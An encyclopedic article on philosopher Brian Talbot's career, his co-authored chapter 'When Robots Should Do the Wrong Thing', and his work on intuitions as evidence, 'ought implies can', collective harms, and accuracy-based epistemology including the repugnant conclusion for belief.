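# Brian Talbot: career and work in ethics, epistemology and robot ethics

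## Education, academic posts and the route to robot ethics

Brian Talbot is an American philosopher. He is an associate professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he has taught since 2018 and held an earlier post. Most of his work is in epistemology, and much of the rest is in ethics. The catalog description of his *The End of Epistemology As We Know It* defines epistemology as "the philosophical study of how we should form our beliefs".

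Talbot's name also comes up in debates on machine ethics because of one chapter, "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), which he wrote with Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) and Duncan Purves of the University of Florida. They argue that robots should sometimes do what would be wrong for a person to do. The subject is related to Talbot's other work in ethics, since robots have different limitations from humans and perhaps no moral obligations. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Meet Professor Brian Talbot* (2018), an interview that introduced him to students, he described that work as a study of how moral obligations interact with human limitations. Talbot had supervised Purves's research at Boulder in 2010–11.

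### Education and posts

After his undergraduate degree, Talbot worked as a lawyer, a preschool teacher and a tutor, but he told the University of Colorado Boulder that none of these jobs made him happy. He hoped that a doctorate in philosophy would help him work out what a better life involved. He also holds a law degree, according to the author's note for Talbot (2023), *The End of Epistemology As We Know It*.

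Talbot received his doctorate from the University of Southern California (USC) in 2009. The *University of Colorado, Boulder* page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his dissertation as *How to Use Intuitions in Philosophy*. An intuition here is an immediate judgment about a case, which philosophers use as evidence for or against a theory. Talbot has said that his early research on philosophical method combined empirical studies, mathematics and computer programming with more traditional epistemology.

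His first job after the doctorate was a fixed-term post at Boulder, according to USC Dornsife's *Placement Record* (2025), a list of where the philosophy school's graduates went. He was there by February 2010, when an Estonian philosophy journal put online his article on psychology and intuitions (Talbot, 2009), which carries a Boulder address. He was still there in the 2010–11 academic year, when he supervised Purves.

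Talbot has also taught at California State University Los Angeles and Washington University in St. Louis. His current department profile at the University of Colorado Boulder lists both as earlier posts, without dates. It lists Washington University first, then Boulder, then Los Angeles. If that order runs from most recent to earliest, he taught in Los Angeles before he moved to Colorado, perhaps while still a doctoral student at USC, also in Los Angeles.

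Talbot later taught at Washington University in St. Louis, which he left for Boulder in 2018. The university's *Past Events* includes a colloquium, "Repugnant Accuracy", that he gave while he was a member there. *Noûs* published his article of the same title in 2019, after he had moved. Older material may still list him at Washington University.

He returned to Boulder in the fall of 2018 as an assistant professor, this time on the tenure track, the route to a permanent post at American universities. The department now lists him as an associate professor. He was probably promoted around or after December 2023, when Oxford University Press released the electronic edition of his book with a note that still called him an assistant professor.

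### Research and teaching

Talbot's department profile lists seven selected works. Five are on epistemology, including his book, which the department dates to 2024 and in which he calls for new rules about what to believe. The other two are on ethics and discuss conflicting obligations and impossible options. The robot chapter is not among the seven.

Law features more in Talbot's teaching than in his publications. His University of Colorado Boulder staff profile, *Talbot, Brian*, lists an advanced undergraduate course in the philosophy of law in ten semesters between fall 2018 and fall 2025. He has also taught a lower-level course, Philosophy and Law, in five semesters. These courses cover what law is, whether people have a moral duty to obey it and what could justify punishment. He has taught undergraduate epistemology five times and a graduate seminar in the subject four times, along with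 introductory philosophy and ethics. No course title on the list mentions robots or technology.

Talbot's remarks on the philosophy of law concern a problem similar to the one in the robot chapter. He told the University of Colorado Boulder that he enjoyed the subject because it separates what we should do, what we should tell people to do and what we should make people do, and connects all of these with human flaws. For example, a lawmaker might ban running red lights even on empty roads, where it is sometimes harmless, because drivers misjudge when a road is empty. The best rule to impose on people can therefore differ from a full account of which acts are right. Similarly, a designer has to decide what to make a machine do, which may differ from what a person should do in its place.

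### Ideas from ethics and epistemology

Talbot's work relies on a handful of ideas that philosophers usually take as known.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Suppose a rescuer has one boat and time for one trip. Five people cling to one rock and one person clings to another. A consequentialist sends the boat to the five because saving five people is a better outcome than saving one. Most other moral theories also imply that the boat should go to the five, but consequentialists differ in holding that outcomes settle every case in the same way.

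Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. For example, a judge might know that a mob will kill three people unless the court condemns somebody for a crime, and that condemning an innocent person would calm the mob. If the trick worked and stayed secret, it might leave more people alive. A deontologist can accept that and still hold that the judge must not condemn the innocent person. Deontologists can also take outcomes into account, and they too can send the boat to the five.

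A moral constraint is a rule, such as the one against killing, that forbids an act even when the act would do more good. Suppose a gunman will kill two hostages unless a bystander shoots a third person. Under a constraint against killing, the bystander must refuse, even though refusing leads to two killings instead of one. The constraint therefore limits what each person may do, rather than setting a goal of keeping the number of killings low.

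Consequentialists find this puzzling, and ask why anyone should be forbidden to reduce the amount of killing if killing is so bad. Deontologists commonly answer that the third person is not a resource for rescuing the hostages, and still has a claim against the bystander despite the gunman's threat. Many also accept that a constraint gives way when enough lives are at stake. Whichever side is right, a constraint applies only if there is someone it binds, so it matters in machine ethics whether a robot is a moral agent, a being that can have duties and be responsible for what it does.

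Aggregation means adding up many small goods or harms so that together they may outweigh one large one. Let *h* be the value of curing one headache and *D* the value of preventing one death. If both are finite and above zero, and the values simply add up, then *n* cures are worth more than preventing the death whenever *n* is larger than *D*/*h*. If preventing a death is worth ten million headache cures, ten million and one cures outweigh it. If death were a thousand times worse, it would take a thousand times as many cures, but a large enough number would still outweigh it.

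Many people find that conclusion hard to accept. They can avoid it by comparing people one at a time. No headache sufferer stands to lose nearly as much as the dying person, so no number of sufferers should take priority. Defenders of aggregation reply that people already accept such trades in ordinary life. Each drive to the pharmacy for a headache pill carries a tiny risk of killing somebody, and over enough trips somebody will die, yet hardly anyone thinks the trips wrong. Opponents can answer that a small risk to each of many people is different from letting an identified person die. The dispute doesn't simply divide consequentialists from deontologists, because a deontologist may also add up benefits when no constraint forbids it.

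An epistemic norm is a rule about what to believe, such as "believe what your evidence supports". For example, a person breaks this norm if a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 90 percent but they believe the day will stay dry because their picnic matters so much to them. They break it even if the day does stay dry. Philosophers can ask whether this norm holds because following it leads to something good or holds whatever the results, much as they ask about the rule against killing. Talbot's work in epistemology draws on this parallel, which connects it to his work in ethics.

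### Jenkins and Purves

Talbot's two co-authors on the robot chapter earned their doctorates at Boulder and work on the ethics of technology, which he does not list among his fields.

Ryan Jenkins finished in 2014, according to *Ryan Jenkins*, a profile from CEVAST, a Prague center that studies values in science and technology. He is now a full professor at Cal Poly in San Luis Obispo and helps direct its Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. Cal Poly's *Ryan Jenkins* lists his fields as applied ethics, especially military ethics and new technology, and normative ethics, especially consequentialism. He once co-chaired the robot ethics committee of the robotics society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association.

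Duncan Purves finished a year earlier, in 2013. His CV lists a year as a lecturer at Boulder, a year at the University of Wyoming and two years as a faculty fellow at New York University before he joined the University of Florida in 2017. He became an associate professor there in August 2021. He has written on harm, death, the treatment of animals and autonomous weapons, which can select targets without human oversight. His University of Florida page, *Duncan Purves, Ph.D*, lists more recent work on predictive policing, the use of algorithms to identify the places and people at highest risk of crime.

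Jenkins and Purves had already written several papers together before their chapter with Talbot. In 2015 they published a paper with Bradley Strawser on autonomous machines and moral judgment, and in 2016 they published three more articles together, two on machines and one on the ethics of war. They later led a project on predictive policing, which the US National Science Foundation funded with $509,946 from 2019. Purves lists only one publication with Talbot.

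### *Robot Ethics 2.0*

The joint chapter appeared in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (Oxford University Press, 2017), a collection of 24 chapters that Jenkins edited with two Cal Poly colleagues, Patrick Lin and Keith Abney. Much of the earlier discussion of robot ethics was about military robots. The editors chose self-driving cars as their main case study because these cars raise questions of liability, psychology and trust at the same time. Other chapters cover care robots, deception by machines, sex with robots and superintelligence.

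Talbot, Jenkins and Purves wrote chapter 17, in the part of the book on applications "from love to war". It comes between Michal Klincewicz's chapter on the difficulties of building machines that reason morally and Leonard Kahn's on whether military robots make armed conflict more likely. The table of contents lists Talbot first, although he would come last alphabetically. This may reflect his share of the work, but co-authors order their names for other reasons too. The University of Florida lists the chapter under a slightly different title, "When AI should do the wrong thing".

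### How the three came to write together

The clearest link between Talbot and his co-authors is Purves's research fellowship. Purves was a graduate student at Boulder by 2007, and his CV lists him as a "Graduate Research Fellow under supervision of Brian Talbot" in the fall of 2010 and the spring of 2011. He and Talbot therefore overlapped at Boulder six years before the chapter came out. The CV does not list what they worked on during the fellowship.

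For Jenkins the overlap is an inference, because neither Cal Poly nor CEVAST gives the year he began his doctorate. American philosophy doctorates commonly take five years or more, so a student who finished in 2014 would probably have been at Boulder in 2010–11. Jenkins and Purves almost certainly knew each other as students, since they finished a year apart and were publishing together soon afterward.

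Purves also spoke about robot ethics at Boulder, at the Rocky Mountain Ethics Congress, a conference he had helped to run as a student. His talk in August 2015 was called "Must robots be consequentialists?" and his talk a year later was called "Should we design artificial intelligence to have false moral beliefs?" The first title is so close to the theme of the 2017 chapter that the talk may have been an early version of it, but Purves names no co-authors for either talk. The second talk's topic is close to Talbot's own research, since Talbot said in his 2018 interview that he was then writing on how false moral beliefs affect people's obligations.

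Jenkins was one of the book's editors, which would easily explain how the chapter came to be included, but not who proposed it or why Talbot joined an existing partnership. By the time it appeared, the three no longer shared a campus. Jenkins was in California, Purves had just moved to Florida, and Talbot would not return to Boulder until the following year.

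## Intuitions as evidence, and duties we cannot fulfil

Talbot's early papers continue his dissertation's work on the use of intuitions in philosophy. Suppose a theory implies that a person in an imaginary case knows what time it is, but nearly everyone who considers the case has the intuition that the person does not know. Many philosophers would count that against the theory. Talbot (2009), in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*, compares this to the use of observation in science, except that philosophers disagree widely about whether intuitions should count as evidence.

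### The challenge from psychology and surveys

In 2001 the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich presented well-known cases from epistemology to people of East Asian and Western background. Some were Gettier cases, in which someone forms a belief sensibly but it is true largely by luck. For example, a person might read the correct time from a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Westerners were more likely to say that the person in such a case had only a belief, not knowledge. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich saw no principled way to prefer one group's reactions, and concluded that theories of knowledge should not rest on such reactions.

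Talbot concedes to the critics that philosophers seldom give reasons for trusting the particular intuitions they use, have no agreed account of where intuitions come from, and know that some are wrong. But he thinks giving up intuitions would be too hasty. He wants philosophers to use psychologists' findings to help them judge when to rely on intuitions.

Talbot's case for psychology starts by defining an intuition as an experience in which something seems true, where the seeming does not come from perception, memory or existing beliefs. Nor can it come entirely from conscious reasoning. If a conclusion seems true to someone only because they have just worked through an argument for it, the seeming adds no evidence beyond the argument itself. So if intuitions are evidence in their own right, they must come at least partly from unconscious processes. People cannot observe those processes by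 introspection, or work out by reasoning alone which of many possible processes is the actual one.

Several philosophers had tried to defend intuitions without appealing to psychology. Ernest Sosa pointed out that people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood vision. Talbot replies that people know roughly when their senses fail, such as when they are very tired or have taken certain drugs, but that nobody has comparable knowledge about intuitions. George Bealer argued that doubts about intuitions rest on intuitions. If intuitions are unreliable, the doubts have no basis, and if they are reliable, we should trust our intuition that they are evidence. Talbot answers that a generally reliable source can still be unreliable on one subject, and that intuitions might be unreliable about themselves.

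Robert Cummins objected that philosophers could check whether intuitions are reliable only if they already knew the right answers, and then they would not need the intuitions. Talbot proposes studying intuitions about everyday matters, such as household objects or other people's behavior, where researchers do know the answers. They could learn what kinds of information intuitions are sensitive to and what distorts them, then apply what they learned to philosophy. This works only if the mind produces both kinds of intuition in similar ways, or at least learns to produce them in similar ways. Talbot thinks the evidence for separate inborn mechanisms is weak, but leaves that debate open.

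### What psychology might change

One of Talbot's examples is moral luck, the idea that people can deserve praise or blame for things outside their control. Suppose two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a child. Many people blame that driver more. But psychologists have found that once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable all along, a tendency called hindsight bias. Readers may therefore unconsciously think the unlucky driver should have seen the accident coming. If so, they are blaming the two drivers for different conduct, and the case does not show that luck affects how much blame someone deserves.

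Talbot applies the same method to the survey of 2001. Research on culture suggested that Americans were more prone than East Asians to explain events by a person's character even when the situation explains them well enough. A Westerner might then see the man with the stopped clock as someone who habitually relies on luck, and deny that he knows the time. East Asians were more prone to hindsight bias, so they might see his true belief as less lucky than it was. Talbot calls this a sketch and admits that the difference in explaining by character is too small to account for the whole result. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan later repeated the test with one Gettier case and reported in 2015 that they found no cultural difference.

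Talbot also makes a positive case for intuitions. He cites experiments in which unconscious processing picked up complex patterns and details that people missed when they thought consciously. Judgments about responsibility, intention or causation may depend on such details, so intuitions could reveal facts about these things as well as about our concepts of them. He describes this argument as "something of a promissory note", and some of the psychological evidence for it has since weakened. In 2015, for example, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues reported a large replication that found no advantage for unconscious thought in complex choices.

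Herman Cappelen gave a more radical reply to the whole dispute, denying that philosophers rely on intuitions at all. If he is right, neither surveys of intuitions nor Talbot's program examines what philosophers actually rely on. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Intuitions, Philosophy, and Experiment*, answered that it would be strange if the psychology of philosophers had no bearing on how well they know things. This seems right, because it matters where philosophers' judgments about cases come from and how often they are wrong, whatever those judgments are called.

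In "Reforming Intuition Pumps" (2013), Talbot turned to how philosophers should gather intuitions. An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to elicit an intuition. Critics had proposed surveying people other than philosophers and had questioned the use of bizarre cases. Talbot accepts that some methods need reform but argues that no single reform suits every project, because the right method depends on what is being studied and why people's intuitions should be evidence about it.

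### Pooling fallible judgments

"Why so Negative?" (2014) more directly defends armchair philosophy, the practice of relying on one's own intuitions and those of colleagues without experiments. Talbot uses probability theory to work out what agreement among fallible people can establish. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a large jury can be much more reliable than any of its members.

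Let *r* be the chance that one person's intuition is correct, *f* the number of people who find a claim intuitive and *a* the number who find its opposite intuitive. If the claim starts with even odds and nobody influences anybody else, the odds in its favor become

(*r* / (1 − *r*))^(*f* − *a*)

Suppose 20 philosophers consider a case, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and they split 15 to 5. Then *r* / (1 − *r*) is 1.5, and *f* − *a* is 10. Since 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, the odds that the majority is right are about 58 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent, even though each philosopher alone is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

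Because the formula depends only on the difference between the two groups, a split of 1,005 to 995 would also give 98 percent. That seems absurd, because so even a split suggests that the intuitions are little better than guesses. Talbot deals with this by treating reliability as unknown and using the pattern of answers to narrow it down. In a simple version, if *r* is equally likely to be 50 or 80 percent, the split of 15 to 5 gives about 93 percent, while the split of 1,005 to 995 gives almost exactly 50 percent. Talbot used a computer to run the calculation with 10,000 possible values of *r*.

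Philosophers also influence one another through shared teachers and reading. If each of the 20 has a 20 percent chance of going along with the majority, the probability that the majority is right falls from 98 to 88 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the probability drops to just under 50 percent, and the three-to-one majority provides no evidence for its view. Each dissenting judgment counts for more than a majority judgment because the dissenter cannot have been following the majority.

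Talbot concludes that armchair philosophy makes sense under a wide range of plausible assumptions, and that philosophers' current situation quite plausibly falls within that range. Critics therefore need evidence that intuitions are unreliable enough, or influence strong enough, to cancel the effect of agreement, not just evidence that intuitions sometimes go wrong. Talbot adds that published studies are a biased sample, since researchers tend to study and report surprising intuitions.

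An anonymous reviewer raised the serious objection that a method should actually lead to the truth, and these calculations show only that it is rational given what philosophers reasonably believe. Talbot replies that he is concerned with rational belief. This answers the reviewer on Talbot's own terms, but his conclusion then depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone who thinks that intuitions are as likely to be worse than chance as better will learn nothing from agreement, however large the majority.

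### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Talbot himself relies on intuitions in his work on obligation, and they conflict there too. According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", often credited to Immanuel Kant, a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, gives an example from the philosopher David Copp. A man is drowning, and sharks would stop Aurelia from reaching him. Aurelia seems to have no duty to rescue him, and the principle explains why.

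Cases against the principle that "ought" implies "can" are just as easy to find. Vranas (2007) defends the principle in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, but opens with a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. and went to the movies instead. At 8:57 the student tells the professor that there is no obligation to hand in the paper because doing so is now impossible, an argument few professors would accept.

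Talbot's paper of 2016, published in the journal *Ergo*, has its thesis in its title: the best argument for the principle works better as an argument against it. He complains in the paper, as Bradley notes, that many supporters of the principle answer objections without really arguing for it. The argument that he turns round is about guidance:

1. Obligations must be able to guide what people do.
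2. An obligation to do the impossible could not guide anybody.
3. So nobody has an obligation to do the impossible.

Talbot accepts the first step and rejects the second. Suppose, for example, that a woman owes $1,000 today and has only $600. She cannot obey the instruction "pay $1,000", but it can still guide her to pay $600 rather than $300, look for the rest, and explain herself to the lender. If her duty to pay $1,000 disappeared as soon as payment became impossible, she would lose the standard for ranking these options.

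The principle also makes it harder for duties to guide people who do not know what they can do. Suppose Aurelia has not noticed the sharks. If "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to save the man, yet she would be right to feel that she must set out. She would have to know whether she could succeed before she knew whether she had the duty. So if duties are supposed to guide people, this seems to be a reason to allow duties they cannot fulfil.

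A supporter of the principle can reply that the debtor has a different duty, to pay as much as she can, which she can fulfil. But the supporter then needs to explain where this duty comes from, and the obvious explanation is that the debtor owes $1,000.

Bradley's stronger reply is that the meaning of "ought" depends on the conversation. When people use it to describe an ideal, it does not imply "can", so the professor can truly say that the paper ought to be in by 9. When they use it to decide what to do, it does imply "can", because nobody can sensibly deliberate about an option they know is unavailable. When they use it to assign blame, it implies "can" unless the person is to blame for the inability, as the student is. If this is right, the principle holds for the sense of "ought" that guides decisions. A defender of Talbot can answer that the debtor uses the full debt to decide what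 to do, so she still takes an ideal she cannot reach into account when deliberating. Bradley could accept that and still deny that she ought, in the sense used for deciding, to pay $1,000.

Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle ‘Ought-Implies-Can’*, disputes the premise that both sides share, arguing that moral obligations need not give guidance at all. If so, the argument from guidance supports neither the principle nor Talbot's rejection of it.

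Some defenses of the principle do not mention guidance. Vranas argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, that reasons correspond to potential actions, and that potential actions correspond to what a person has the ability and opportunity to do. Streumer also defends arguments that start from reasons, meaning considerations that a person should take into account when deliberating. Talbot's supporters would probably dispute the link between reasons and potential actions, since the debtor seems to have a reason to pay the whole $1,000. Copp's own argument, as van Someren Greve explains in *‘Ought’, ‘Can’, and Fairness*, is that a requirement people cannot meet would be unfair and that morality contains no unfair requirements.

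Surveys support the principle less than its reputation as common sense would suggest. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment about a man who could not keep a promise. When this was his own fault, 60 percent of participants said that he ought to keep it, even though they knew he was unable to. In a follow-up with less blameworthy characters, participants' judgments of what someone ought to do did not correlate significantly with their judgments of what that person could do. Bradley's view predicts the first result, because the man was to blame for his inability. The second is harder for Bradley to explain. But the surveys are evidence about how people use "ought", and a philosopher who thinks that ordinary usage is confused can accept the results and keep the principle.

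### Harms that no one person can prevent

A different problem arises when people could easily do what seems to be their duty, but doing it would change almost nothing. For example, one person's emissions have almost no effect on climate change. In *Collective action problems and conflicting obligations*, Talbot (2018) asks when people must still avoid joining a group that causes great harm.

Many consequentialists answer with expected value, the size of each possible result multiplied by its chance. Suppose a shop orders chickens in batches of 100. A customer who skips one chicken has a 1 in 100 chance of canceling a batch, so skipping it spares one chicken on average. Talbot thinks that in many real cases the expected benefit is too small to create a duty. Hedden also rejects the general argument in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, arguing that some collective problems have no trigger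 point like the shop's order, and that expected value cannot settle some of those that do because they involve infinities.

Talbot bases his alternative on cases such as one in which Barry shoots Abel, whom machines are about to shoot dead whatever Barry does. Barry's shot makes no difference to whether Abel dies, but it still seems wrong. Talbot argues that Barry disrespects the value of Abel's life by adding another cause to a harm he knows will happen. Likewise, people can have a duty to stay out of a group that does great harm, even if the harm would happen without them.

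Such duties can be weak. Suppose an election has a good, a moderate and a bad candidate. Voting for the moderate may mean helping to defeat the good candidate, which is a reason to vote for the good one. But if the bad candidate is much worse, the small chance of keeping them out may create a duty to vote for the moderate, and Talbot says this duty, which is based on making a difference, then outweighs the other. He is unsure how duties not to take part compare with duties against other acts that have no effect, such as a lie that nobody notices.

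A well-known example from Derek Parfit poses a problem for this account. A thousand torturers each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. No single increase is a significant harm, so Talbot's explanation of why Barry acts wrongly does not cover the torturers. He reports that people's intuitions waver once they understand that the torturers share no aim and that none of them makes a noticeable difference. That report needs support from research on what causes the reaction, by the standard of his own 2009 paper.

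### Ranking the impossible

Talbot returned to duties that people cannot fulfil in *Why Impossible Options Are Better* (Talbot 2020), published in *Utilitas* the following year. The paper discusses consequentializing, the project of reproducing a deontological theory's verdicts by ranking outcomes. Moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, are a difficulty for this project. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen gives the example of David, who has made separate promises to call his wife and a friend at exactly 5 p.m. Some theories imply that whatever David does is wrong. But if the right act is the best one available, at least one of his options must be permissible.

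Talbot's solution is to include impossible acts in the ranking. Suppose calling both people is worth 10, calling David's wife 6, calling the friend 5 and calling nobody 0. The best option is to call both, which David cannot do, so everything he can do falls short and counts as wrong. On this ranking, calling nobody is also worse than making one call. Talbot argues that theories need such degrees of wrongness and an account of what people should do when they are going to fail in some duty. He argues that the other ways of consequentializing dilemmas are inadequate.

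Suikkanen had argued that every way of doing it either makes the theory imply dilemmas where there intuitively are none or requires extra assumptions that have no independent support. In one of Suikkanen's cases, someone promises to meet a friend at a café, and a demon then threatens the friend with 20 years of excruciating pain if they meet. Plainly the person should stay away, and this does not look like a dilemma. Yet meeting the friend without the pain would be better than either available option, so if the ranking includes that impossible act, staying away comes out as wrong.

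Talbot could say that staying away is only slightly wrong, or could give a rule for which impossible acts to include. Suikkanen finds a version of the first answer attractive, but points out that it still does not match a common-sense theory on which the case is not a dilemma. The second answer needs a reason, other than that it gives the intuitive result, for leaving out the painless meeting while keeping David's two simultaneous calls.

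## What we should believe, and whether it matters

Most of Talbot's work since 2014 is about why it matters what we believe. Many epistemologists answer this much as consequentialists answer questions about action. They hold that good results justify epistemic norms, a view called epistemic consequentialism, and the result they usually have in mind is accuracy, or closeness to the truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, the view is attractive because it promises to explain why a norm holds. For instance, if people who respect their evidence tend to have accurate beliefs, that is a good reason to respect it. Some consequentialists also value wisdom or understanding, but most keep accuracy as an important part of the goal.

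### Believing one thing in order to learn others

Suppose a foundation will fund a scientist only if she sincerely believes in God, for which she has too little evidence. With the money she would discover many truths. She clearly has some reason to believe, but most epistemologists would call it a practical reason, like a bribe, and deny that it could make her belief justified. In "Truth Promoting Non-Evidential Reasons for Belief" (2014), Talbot argues that such a reason can justify a belief in the same sense that evidence can. He combines three claims that many epistemologists accept:

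1. Duties about what to believe have a source.
2. Their source is a goal that includes having true beliefs.
3. These duties have real authority over us.

If the goal is to have true beliefs, whatever serves that goal seems to be a reason for belief. Philosophers who deny that a bribe is a reason to believe something usually point out that money has nothing to do with truth. They cannot dismiss the scientist's reason that way, because her belief would lead her to more truths.

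Talbot concedes that this is counterintuitive, but he is less interested in which duties seem intuitive than in which have authority and why. He adds that only very large benefits could justify believing something against conclusive evidence, so such cases are rare. Cases in which someone should believe something on too little evidence may be much more common.

One odd consequence is that Pascal's wager seems to give people an epistemic reason to believe in God as well as a practical one. Pascal argued that people should believe because the possible reward is infinite. That reward might include infinitely many true beliefs in the afterlife. Talbot answers that the usual objections to the wager still apply, such as that a different god might reward different beliefs.

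Clayton Littlejohn replied before the paper was in print, arguing in *Are Epistemic Reasons Reasons to Promote?* that someone could accept all three claims and still reject Talbot's conclusion. They could hold that the goal is knowledge, and that a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge. In one example, an eccentric offers an envelope containing ten secrets to anyone who takes a pill that induces a certain belief and then passes a lie-detector test to prove it worked. Taking the pill would lead to ten new truths, but the induced belief would not be knowledge, so on this view it would be unjustified.

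Littlejohn compares this to Kantian ethics. Kantians think moral duties come from the value of autonomous people, but they do not conclude that we may lie to some people or enslave them if that would promote this value overall. They think we should respect autonomy, which is different from producing as much of it as possible. Someone might take the same attitude to truth and refuse to believe without evidence even when refusing means missing out on other truths. This is a good objection, because Talbot's three claims do not include a further one he needs, that the right response to the value of truth is to get more of it.

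Littlejohn also argues that reasons of Talbot's kind can never justify a belief. Suppose someone's evidence is evenly balanced on whether the number of stars is even, and they know that believing it is even would reveal several unrelated truths. Littlejohn thinks they still should not believe it. If the basic norm is that we ought to believe something exactly when it is true, other truths cannot outweigh it, because "belief serves a single master". Talbot can reply that he starts from a goal and wants to know why people who care about truth should accept a norm that leaves them with less of it. The norm is also very demanding, since taken literally it obliges people to believe every truth, including the exact number of dust motes on the desk.

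### The repugnant conclusion

Trivial truths like that are at the center of Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* (2019), which applies a famous problem from population ethics to belief. Derek Parfit set out the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the value of a world is the total well-being of everyone in it. If ten billion people have excellent lives, worth 100 each, the total is one trillion. If two trillion people have lives barely worth living, worth 1 each, the total is two trillion, so their world is better. The same reasoning implies that for any world full of good lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

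Jennifer Carr and Richard Pettigrew had already discussed a version of this for belief. It concerns credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Someone with no idea how a coin landed has a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads. If it did land heads, a credence of 0.501 is very slightly accurate and one of 0.99 is very accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Subtracting each score from 0.25 therefore gives accurate credences a positive value, and a credence of *c* in a true claim is worth

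0.25 − (1 − *c*)²

Suppose one person has a credence of 0.99 in each of ten important truths. Each credence is worth 0.2499, so the total is 2.499. Another person has a credence of 0.501 in each of many trivial truths, and each of these credences is worth 0.000999. The second person needs only 2,502 of them to exceed the first person's total.

Talbot's own, more extreme example compares near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint inklings about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary point in space and time. If accuracy simply adds up, enough inklings are better than all human wisdom, which he thinks is obviously false. The usefulness of human wisdom does not explain this reaction, because the inklings also seem worse than certainty about elegant theorems with no practical use.

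The obvious repairs to the theory also have problems. If the value of someone's beliefs is their average accuracy, a person who is certain of one truth and has no other beliefs does as well as an omniscient being. The same is true if inaccuracy subtracts value and accuracy adds none. Another repair is to give positive value only to credences in truths above some high threshold, such as 0.9. On a simple scale, a credence of 0.89 in a truth would then be worth −0.01, and complete confidence in a falsehood −0.9. Gaining 91 true beliefs with a credence of 0.89 would therefore be worse than becoming certain of something false. Making each belief count for less as the total number of beliefs grows doesn't help either, because learning something worthwhile could then make a person's beliefs worse overall.

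Talbot's solution is to distinguish interesting topics from boring ones. An accurate belief about a boring topic, such as the phone number of a stranger's grandparents in 1972, has either no epistemic value or an infinitesimal amount, so small that no number of such beliefs could match the value of one accurate belief about an interesting topic. The same distinction would be appalling in ethics, where it would mean that some people's lives hardly count however good they are, but it is common sense that some things are not worth knowing.

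The problem can still arise when a few firm beliefs are compared with many faint inklings, all about interesting topics. Talbot suggests that there may not be enough interesting topics for this to happen, or that it would be less troubling if it did. He does not say what makes a topic interesting, or whether that depends partly on practical concerns.

Pettigrew prefers to accept the repugnant conclusion for belief because he thinks the alternatives are at least as implausible. Talbot replies that Pettigrew did not consider the distinction between interesting and boring topics. Talbot also thinks accepting the conclusion would defeat the purpose of the theory. Someone could define "PaintDryTime" as the number of minutes a person spends watching paint dry and work out which rules maximize it, but this would give nobody a reason to follow those rules. Similarly, a sum of accuracy that ranks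 the inklings above human wisdom does not measure anything worth having.

### Why coherence is no longer guaranteed to help

Talbot's solution creates difficulties for one of the main achievements of accuracy-based epistemology, an argument that credences should be coherent, meaning that they should obey the laws of probability. For example, it is incoherent to be more confident that it will rain tomorrow than that it will rain or snow, because rain makes both claims true. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in rain or snow. They could switch to a coherent 0.55 in each. The total Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

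| Tomorrow's weather | Incoherent credences (0.7 and 0.4) | Coherent credences (0.55 and 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| Snow but no rain | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.605 |

Defenders of the argument have shown that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is certain to be more accurate. This seems an excellent reason to be coherent.

But suppose that it rains, and that only the claim about rain is interesting. The incoherent person scores 0.09 on that claim, which is better than the coherent person's 0.2025. The coherent person does better on the other claim, but that claim is boring, so the advantage counts for almost nothing. Incoherence therefore leads to the better result in at least one possible situation, and coherence is no longer certain to be an improvement.

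A defender of coherence could say that it is still the better bet. Talbot answers that this depends on how likely each topic is to be interesting, and that the person's estimates of those chances might be incoherent too. The defender would have to explain why those estimates should be coherent, but many of them concern boring matters, so the problem arises again.

Another defense is that people are bad at recognizing what is boring and would do better to treat every topic as interesting. Talbot replies that this depends on their circumstances. If only 1 in 10,000 claims is interesting, a person will almost always be right to call a claim boring, even if they miss 99 percent of the interesting ones.

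These arguments do not show that people should usually be incoherent. The original argument for coherence still works for any set of claims that are all necessarily interesting. But philosophers wanted to show that everyone should be coherent about everything, and some of their arguments for other norms, such as those for updating beliefs on new evidence, rely on that conclusion.

### Socks, keys and the meaning of life

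Talbot (2021), in *Epistemic repugnance four ways*, argues that valuing something other than accuracy would not help a consequentialist avoid the problem. He uses four types of problem case that have no parallel in ethics to argue that, whatever epistemic value is, beliefs about some topics have at most an infinitesimal amount of it. If so, it is hard to explain why epistemic norms apply to those beliefs.

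The following year he turned to beliefs that have some value but not much. In *Headaches for epistemologists*, Talbot (2022) imagines someone who must lose either all their certainty about a very important topic, such as the meaning of life, or a little certainty about each of their everyday beliefs, such as where their keys are or what color their socks are. He thinks they should accept the everyday losses, however many there are. But he also thinks they should give up a tiny bit of certainty about the meaning of life if the alternative is losing all certainty about most everyday matters.

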